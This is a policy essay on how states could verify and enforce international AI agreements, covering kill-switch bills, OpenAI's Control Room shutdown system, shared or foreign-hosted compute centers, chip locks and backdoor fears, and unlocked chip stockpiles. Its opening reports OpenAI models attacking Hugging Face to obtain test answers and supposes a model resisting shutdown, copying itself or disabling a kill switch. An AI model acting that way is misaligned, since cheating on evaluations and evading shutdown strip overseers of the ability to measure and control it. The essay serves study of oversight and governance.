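Legislators and companies have begun to work on shutdown powers at home, for a different reason. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. That week, on July 23, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

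The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and brought in at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Their operators would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order these steps after certain incidents, for instance if a system resisted a lawful shutdown instruction, or if its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

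The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. A request the secretary did not answer within five days would count as rejected. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup.

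Such a law would help the United States carry out an agreement, because the government could order companies to stop. It would not bind the government, just as the locks on nuclear weapons do not bind a president. As drafted, it would not cover a secret government project, because such a project would have no customers or revenue. Semafor notes that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. An expired chip license would stop a model whether or not it resisted, but would not stop a copy on other chips.

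OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built for the company's own research, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps. Another model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all research jobs that depend on it stop until it is working again.

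Control Room works on the same principle as an expiring chip license. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures, so at least one large developer can distinguish research from public services in its own records. A rival state would still need a way to check those records and a lock that OpenAI's administrators could not remove.

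Rival states might also want a slower shutdown switch than a company that has lost control of a model and wants to stop it in seconds. Two governments in a crisis need time to ask whether a breach was a mistake, as the 30-day sanctions snapback process in the Iran nuclear deal allowed. But the suspected state's chips keep running in the meantime. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 35 seconds and about 10<sup>26</sup> in 30 days, enough for a very large training run.

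## Computing centers under joint or foreign control

A state that keeps its AI chips in its own buildings can disconnect them, open them and try to break their locks for as long as it likes. Governments could prevent this by changing who controls the buildings. They might do all frontier training, the training of the most advanced models, in one international center. They might keep their national centers but give a rival's inspectors a say over each training run. Or they might use compute escrow, in which a state keeps some of its chips on territory it does not control and uses them over a network.

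Joint or foreign control of a computing center may bind a state through physical custody of the chips, the staff who run them, the keys that unlock them, or the center's location, which determines whose soldiers can get there first. Different parties can control each of these. For instance, Ukraine had custody of the Soviet warheads on its territory, while Moscow had the codes.

### The Baruch Plan

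In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented the offer to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining to plutonium production, and would license and inspect less dangerous work.

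Much of the plan came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the State Department that spring. The report argued that inspectors could not reliably police dangerous plants under national control, because a government could convert a peaceful plant to make bombs. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants over many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would warn other countries, which would have similar plants within their own borders.

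The negotiations stalled over which side would have to trust the other first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own program before then, relying only on an American promise to give up its bombs afterward. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet government, which was usually outvoted in the United Nations, expected an American-led majority to use this rule against it.

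Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. The United States would then have given up its advantage before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. At the end of December the commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Both proposed sequences required one side to trust the other's promises. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, though, because Stalin wanted a bomb in any case.

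AI chips would make part of this problem easier, because two states can move them to a shared center in matching batches, and either can stop if the other does. The leading state's training methods and finished models are harder to trade this way, because a partner cannot give them back once it has learned them.

### A shared center for frontier training

Most current proposals for joint AI projects leave out the main rival. Belfield describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites. It would begin with a pilot project, grow as results came in, absorb the remaining separate projects and seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. Belfield considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable. The partnership might bind the allies to each other, but China would have no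 more control over it than over an American national project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the arguments for and against a shared project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. A newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, attributes most of the expected gains to two features. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and it would reduce the risk of the leading country sliding into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training anywhere else. Votes would follow ownership shares, with 52 percent for the United States.

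With that share, the United States alone could win any simple majority vote, so voting would not be enough to restrain it. Dividing control of the chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among member governments might restrain it more. If running the project's best model required keys from three member governments, an American president could not gain sole use of it just by sending troops to the building. That protection would fail if someone had already copied the unencrypted weights.

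The project's model is Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the organization's permanent agreements took effect in 1973. It began to face competition from domestic satellite systems in that decade, regional systems in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, and it was privatized in 2001. Intelsat is good evidence that states can own a strategic technology together, but weaker evidence that they can keep a monopoly on it, since members and outsiders built alternatives once they could afford to.

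An international body could also hold most of the world's frontier compute at a few sites, probably starting with the largest existing datacenters, where members would run their AI models as well as train them. The body could then punish a breach in steps, by cutting a member off from the newest models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power. Members holding perhaps 30 percent of the votes could have the power to switch off the body's chips, as a check on it. A majority could not then shield a dangerous project, but any group with 30 percent could stop everyone's work and demand concessions for restarting it.

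A single center may be impractical because of the size required. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could require tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Several sites in different countries would be easier to supply and would reduce the host's advantage. If the only site were in the United States, every member except the United States would have to rely on another country's courts, police and soldiers to respect the agreement.

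A monopoly also has to keep everyone else from training. Belfield proposes letting only states with certified regulation import advanced chips, but this gives little leverage over a country that can make its own or already has a large stock.

### National centers with a rival's inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would leave the large datacenters where they are and the chips with their owners. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body under the council would handle daily work and serve all member states.

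The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation some developers have already used to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they want to leave a margin for better training methods. They would also restrict research into such methods.

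Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility it had declared. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of 16 H100s to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger datacenter and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

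A developer planning a run between the two limits would go through these steps:

1. Its government reports the run to the technical body, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, who must be physically present at the datacenter, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both sides approve in writing. Either can refuse or require changes.
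4. The technical body monitors the run. It can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

A French laboratory would therefore need American and Chinese consent, and an American one would need China's.

These rules depend on staff, because the inspectors' approval is a document and the draft does not require the chips to check for it. If the host government orders its engineers to start a run anyway, the inspectors can only report it. They have even less power to stop it than the American sentry with his carbine on the German runway. A datacenter with 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would pass the upper limit in about seven hours but would need nearly ten months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If a dangerous model takes a run that large, setting the limit this low gives other states months to act after the inspectors' alarm, but they may have only hours if better methods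 make a much smaller run dangerous.

Scher and colleagues also list stronger tools, such as chips that the Executive Council can deactivate remotely when it cannot verify compliance. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China would apparently each have to agree to the deactivation of their own chips. Surprise inspections of suspected sites also need the council's approval, and each council member can veto decisions of the technical body. The council could therefore act without a country's consent against any country except the United States and China, the two whose breach would matter most.

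The draft relies on force against those two. A member with credible evidence that another is working toward superintelligence may act alone, normally after trying sanctions and the Security Council. It may sabotage the work, seize chips or bomb datacenters, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. The arrangement resembles the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with inspectors and written rules added. Chips gathered at a few known sites are easier to watch and to destroy. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips instead, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

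Inspectors would miss any chips in hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find secret datacenters with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

For states that fear a partner will withdraw, Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, licenses that several parties must sign, and moving important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it. The draft itself requires none of these.

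### Chips on foreign soil

Infrastructure in a third country can serve as a deposit. A deposit usually stops binding a state once it is returned. In Patell and Guest's example, the United States gets its money back on a fixed date, so it can behave well until then and break its promise the next day. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely, because the United States could still use them over a network to train and run models. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit some years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

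The necessary size of the deposit depends on its purpose. If it is meant to slow a forbidden training run substantially, it has to include most of the state's chips. Suppose state A owns 1 million chips and is tempted by a forbidden run that would occupy all of them for 100 days. If 200,000 are abroad and A loses them when it starts the run, the remaining 800,000 can finish it in 125 days. The run would take 1,000 days only if A kept 900,000 chips abroad.

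A smaller deposit could still work as a fine if it were worth more to A than the breach. To keep the fine from becoming trivial to a country made rich by AI, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. A deposit of chips would also need topping up as A adds chips at home, because the share of its compute at risk would shrink. If A has 200,000 chips abroad and 200,000 at home, half of its compute is at risk. With 800,000 at home, the share falls to a fifth.

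If two rival states each keep chips in the other's territory as a deposit against a breach, the exchange penalizes a violator only if the seized chips are useless to whoever takes them, or if a third party holds both deposits. Otherwise, if A keeps 100,000 chips in B and B keeps 100,000 similar chips in A, each can seize the other's after a breach, and both end up with as many as before.

Two rival states could use a neutral datacenter run by a third party, either a country close to neither side or an international institution. Both rivals would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out without the consent of both. They could begin with a small center used only to check evidence about compliance, and later add chips for ordinary work in equal steps. Each might place its chips for developing new models there and keep at home the chips its armed forces depend on. Construction could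 start now, but no publicly known method can reliably protect the center's contents against the most capable states.

That weakness matters because A's models and data would be abroad along with its chips. The host can watch the traffic, restrict who enters and try to steal what is inside. A would therefore want to be able to erase its own data immediately. But if either rival could wipe the whole center, it could destroy the other's work in a dispute.

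The last problem Patell and Guest raise is that a country strong enough to overpower its rival may also be able to seize its chips back from a small neutral host. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it sees the attack on the rival, so the attacker would have to strike both at once. This assumes that a small country would dare to destroy a great power's property while that power's army is attacking. Doing nothing would be easier for the host, so chips that stop working unless the host and the rival keep renewing their licenses are a more believable threat.

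The rival cannot learn from any of this how many chips A has at home. Without a reliable count, it cannot know whether A has deposited 90 percent of its compute or 9 percent.

### When the host takes over

The host state itself may seize the chips. Suppose A and B each place 100,000 H100s in a neutral center in state H, and H's army occupies the building and sends the foreign staff home. H now has 200,000 working chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they can complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. Losing the staff delays H only until it finds other engineers who know this common type of chip.

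If the chips need a new license every twelve hours, signed by both A and B, H can perform at most 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before they stop. To continue computing after that, H has to break the locks. A and B have still lost all 200,000 chips, whether or not H can use them, and H can offer to reopen the center in return for a loan or a border province.

Splitting the site reduces both H's gain and the owners' loss. With 50,000 chips in each of four countries, H gets a quarter of the compute and A and B keep the rest.

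| Arrangement | What H can do with the seized chips | What A and B lose |
|---|---|---|
| One site, no licenses | A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two weeks | 200,000 chips |
| One site, twelve-hour licenses | At most 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, unless H breaks the locks | 200,000 chips |
| Four sites, no licenses | A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two months | 50,000 chips |
| Four sites, twelve-hour licenses | At most 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, unless H breaks the locks | 50,000 chips |

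More hosts also mean a greater chance that one of them will seize its site. If each has a 2 percent chance per year of doing so, independently of the others, the yearly chance of losing at least one site rises from 2 percent with one host to almost 8 percent with four. The average loss stays the same, but the chance of losing every site falls from 2 percent to less than one in a million, and no single host can seize more than a quarter of the chips. This protection depends on the hosts being unlikely to act together, so four members of one alliance would be a poor choice.

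The parties could also split the power supply, for example by running the only high-voltage line to H's site from a neighboring country. The neighbor could then switch off the center within minutes of a seizure. With cooling and other equipment, 50,000 H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts, which most countries could supply from their own grid after some weeks or months of construction. Datacenters normally have backup generators, so the parties would also have to limit the fuel on the site and accept more outages. A foreign power line would therefore only delay H's use of a seized center, and the neighbor could use its control of the line as leverage.

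A finished model may be worth more to H than the chips, so H could wait until A completes a large training run and then seize the center. A can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key at home, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. The protection therefore depends on an enclosure that erases its keys before H's engineers can get inside.

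## The Nvidia H20 dispute and the fear of backdoors

A state that uses AI chips with built-in locks has to trust that the manufacturer made the locks to do only what the agreement says. A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives its designer access or control the user did not agree to. In 2025 the Chinese government raised concerns that Nvidia's H20 chip might contain a backdoor. Nobody has publicly shown that it does, but the chip's sales in China never recovered.

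### A summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and made it slower than the H100 to comply with American export controls. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licenses for the H20 as well, which halted sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

Members of Congress were more worried about the faster chips that smugglers were taking to China. That spring Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters about a planned bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for stopping chips from starting up without a proper export license. On May 15 Foster and seven other lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address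 AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would bar chip companies from exporting a chip without technology that verifies its location. The bill did not require the start-up lock Foster had described.

On July 31 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also pointed to calls in Congress for chips to be tracked. It published no evidence that the H20 had any such feature.

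Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, replied within days. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Chinese customers had no way to check this because the H20's design is a trade secret.

Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million worth from August to October. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a faster chip, the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under the licenses for those sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

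Fear of backdoors is probably only part of the reason Beijing objects to the H20. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and an accusation that Nvidia cannot disprove furthers that goal. In talks on an AI agreement, a government could similarly reject a lock by claiming it contained a backdoor, even if it disliked the lock for other reasons.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

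The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the secretary of commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. The mechanism could consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, or of periodic audits at the customer's site, so the chips themselves might not have to change. The secretary would also have to write rules for reporting tampering and any chips the mechanism could not account for.

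The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanisms. The committee's text also gives the department two years to assess stronger ones and, if it chooses to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be mandatory until December 2030. Rehman objects that a company expecting a periodic audit can move incriminating items off the site beforehand, so some inspections should come at short notice, as they do at nuclear sites. The text also lets the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty.

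In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so the only source for the remark is Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. His account is still plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100s.

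On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American export auditors. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg sees this as a departure from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

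In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China" and warned of damage to supply chains. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to be included in the defense bill. By December 4 the final text had not yet appeared.

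The location checks in the act would not let the United States turn off a chip. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid operating license before it could connect. Although the Chinese regulators had no published evidence about the H20, they were right that some American lawmakers wanted to be able to disable exported chips.

### Finding a chip by timing its answers

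The most promising way to track a chip at a distance is to time its responses. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its own key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. If a chip registered in Singapore is in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, its response to a server in Singapore will take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a response to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device near the server.

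*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the accuracy and security of several methods, and how well regulators could verify and repeat the checks. It favors this kind of timing, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET concludes that such a system would have a feasible but non-trivial cost, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its significant shortcomings.

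Voltgrid News relays some of these. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it can't reliably distinguish neighboring datacenters. It also doesn't reveal who is using a chip, which matters because customers can rent one from another country. Well-equipped adversaries might also be able to fake a chip's location.

In an agreement between states, location checks could help keep a register of chips accurate, but they would not show whether a chip was being used in a forbidden training run. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest among chip companies, but China would be unlikely to accept an operator that its rival had chosen. China might also fear that a list of its datacenters' locations could be used to target them.

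### Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

Governments have good reason to suspect foreign security equipment. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The agencies had the company sell many customers machines with weakened ciphers, then read those customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018, and the public did not learn who had owned the company until 2020. Switzerland's neutrality had been one reason to buy from Crypto AG, so a neutral manufacturer of chip locks would reassure a government only if the government could also check the product.

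Publishing the design may not be enough either. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Computers use random numbers to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read messages encrypted with those keys.

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by set rules. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding that number from the original point and the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step, it multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of the result. It also multiplies P by s and uses a coordinate of that result as the next s.

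Now suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. This person sees an output, tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which contains the generator's next secret number. From then on its output is predictable. Nobody else can find d, even with the complete design.

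Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had put the weakness there on purpose, and NIST dropped the method the following year. Intruders had already exploited the weakness in 2012 at Juniper, a network equipment company that used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own Q. They replaced that Q in Juniper's code, apparently to decrypt its customers' traffic, and the company did not discover the change until 2015.

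### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Reber argues that any kill switch built into a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states will eventually use. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The Juniper case supports his argument, since the intruders only had to change a number in an existing mechanism.

His own example, the Clipper chip, supports him less well. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 and planned to hold copies of its keys so that police could listen in. Each message carried a data field that helped the police find the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could forge this field in about 65,000 tries on average, and then encrypt messages that the police could not read. The attack did not help strangers eavesdrop on users. A similar flaw in a chip lock would let a violator unlock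 its own chips without disrupting anyone else's.

Supporters of such hardware reply that it need not be secret. An essay by one of the FlexHEG's designers, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a three-year public program costing about $30 million. Engineers would develop the hardware openly so that independent researchers could search it for backdoors. The hardware could also protect its owner by making AI models harder to steal or sabotage. Open development addresses Reber's warning about secret backdoors, but Reber also rejects known controls that users cannot turn off.

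Another reply is that Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure. They accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, so anyone who stole its signing key could write firmware that disables them, and a government might order Nvidia to do the same. A lock that needs several governments' signatures would be harder to misuse. But an owner can refuse a suspicious firmware update and keep using the chip, whereas a chip with an expiring license stops if the renewal does not arrive. Hackers who disrupted the licensing body for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it. Reber's argument is therefore much stronger against expiring licenses than against location checks, which cannot stop a chip.

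### Making a lock that a rival can check

When two rivals agree to lock their chips, each worries that the lock on its own chips does more than they agreed, such as spying or shutting the chips down on a hidden command. Each also worries that the other has kept a way around its own lock.

Open designs help with both fears. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, publish designs for a "root of trust". This is a small circuit that guards a chip's keys and checks its firmware when the chip starts. Anyone can study these designs and report flaws, and engineers could use them to build a license checker. However, publishing a design does not prove that the factory built the same circuit and added nothing. The rest of the AI chip, with its tens of billions of transistors, would probably remain secret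 and could hide a backdoor.

Rivals could also design the lock together and require a reason for every choice. Engineers often take fixed numbers from a source that nobody could have manipulated, such as the digits of pi. If the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had used a public formula to derive Q from such digits, users could have been confident that nobody knew d. Unexplained choices cause suspicion even when they are harmless. IBM developed the DES cipher in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. The reasons for its internal tables were kept secret, so outsiders suspected a backdoor. The tables turned out to resist a code-breaking technique that researchers outside IBM and the NSA discovered only around 1990.

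The DES story also shows the limits of joint design, because one side may know of an attack that the other doesn't. That side could propose a design with a plausible reason for every part without disclosing the weakness. A deliberate programming error can also look like an honest mistake.

The parties can check what the factory made by taking finished chips apart layer by layer, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany tested this on four chips after making 40 small changes to the design files. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which used 28-nanometer technology. AI chips use technology several generations finer. Imaging also cannot reveal what firmware a chip will run later.

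Examiners have to choose the chips at random after they are finished, or the manufacturer could set aside clean ones. The number of chips they need depends on the purpose of the backdoor. To shut down a rival's computing, the manufacturer would have to alter a large share of the chips. If it altered half, the chance that ten random chips would all be clean is less than 1 in 1,000. Spying may require altering far fewer. If only 1,000 in a million were altered, examiners would have to destroy about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost $90 million.

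Paired processors, one from each bloc, would spare the parties from having to prove that either one is honest. A simple circuit that both sides can examine would compare their outputs. Airliners use a similar method against accidental design errors. The flight computers of the Boeing 777, for example, each contain processors from three different manufacturers. Against deliberate cheating, the protection depends on how many processors have to approve:

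| Processors on A's chips | Can A secretly unlock them? | Can B's processor stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| One, built by A | Yes | There is none |
| One, built by B | Only by breaking it or with B's help | Yes |
| One from each; both must approve | Only by breaking B's or with B's help | Yes |
| One from each; either can approve | Yes | No |
| One each from A, B and C; two must approve | Only by breaking another processor or with help from B or C | Only with C's help |

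The majority rule gives the best protection, but it requires a third manufacturer that neither rival secretly controls. Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from an independent company, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Any foreign processor that handles A's work could also be built to leak it, for instance through tiny variations in the timing of its answers, so it should have no outside connection of its own.

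The sealed enclosure is the safest part for A to let a rival build, because it needs no access to data. A can X-ray a sample, cut it open and shield the datacenter against radio signals. A would still have to look for a sensor that reports tampering when it receives a hidden command, causing the device to erase its keys, or for a battery designed to fail after two years.

A license processor built by B is more dangerous, because B could add a circuit that makes it reject valid licenses after it receives a secret 128-bit number. A could not find the number by trial and error, since testing every possibility at a billion per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. If the processor also receives the AI chip's incoming data, as the one in a FlexHEG does, B could send the number inside an ordinary question to a chatbot. Years of normal operation would not reassure A, because B might wait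 for a war to send it. Images of sample chips might reveal the extra circuit, but A could lose its whole supply of computing power if it failed to recognize it.

If B built A's license processors and A overlooked a kill switch in one, B could shut down A's datacenters without warning. A would be safer building the processors itself to a joint design and letting B choose samples to take apart. A might then hide a way around the lock, and inspectors would have to look for signs that A was using it. But if B missed the bypass, it would be no worse off than if A's chips had never had a lock, provided B had not relaxed its other checks or given up more computing power in return.

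## Unlocked chips, domestic factories and stockpiles

A lock on an AI chip binds a state only while the state uses that chip. No AI chip on sale today has an expiring license or a signature check for training runs. A state could therefore obey every rule on its new, locked chips and break its promise on chips that it bought before the locks existed, made in its own factories, hid, or reported lost.

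### Chips already sold

Analysts measure the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a total of 20.2 million, which the research institute Epoch AI estimated around the end of 2025. Capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the total is now probably about 50 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

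Suppose every new chip has a lock from January 2027, and nobody alters or scraps the old ones. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 125 million H100-equivalents after one year, and the original 50 million, which have no locks, make up 40 percent of it. After four years they make up 2.6 percent. The unlocked share falls much more slowly if manufacturers only repeat their 2026 output of about 30 million H100-equivalents each year, and it does not fall if governments freeze production.

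| Years after locks become compulsory | Unlocked share, total grows 2.5-fold a year | Unlocked share, constant output of 30 million a year | Unlocked share, production frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 36% | 100% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 29% | 100% |

The 50 million unlocked H100-equivalents remain after four years in every column. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI. One percent of the unlocked chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could do that much computation in a month.

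Aarne and Petrie have a partial answer. Better training methods help the owners of large clusters as well as small ones, so they expect those with the most compute to stay ahead and to use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. By that standard, old chips matter less every year, because the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a frontier run four years from now would use 625 times as much compute as Grok 4, and would take all 50 million unlocked H100-equivalents six months to complete.

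This argument fails if the agreement caps the size of training runs. Training runs on locked chips would then stop growing, and a state with 500,000 unlocked chips could overtake everyone who kept to the cap. A stricter cap reduces the number of hidden chips a state needs to get ahead.

Under a limit on chip production, too, locked chips may never outnumber unlocked ones, although fewer chips are easier to count. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found production caps in two of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues. Such an agreement would have to provide for guarding, converting or dismantling the old unlocked chips.

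Hardware locks will also take time to arrive. The estimate that Ansari cites allows four years for deployment, which roughly fits the table, since fast growth over that period would leave unlocked chips a small share of the total. But factories would keep making unlocked chips during the 18 months to four years of development before that. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the 50 million would become about 200 million after 18 months and nearly 2 billion after four years.

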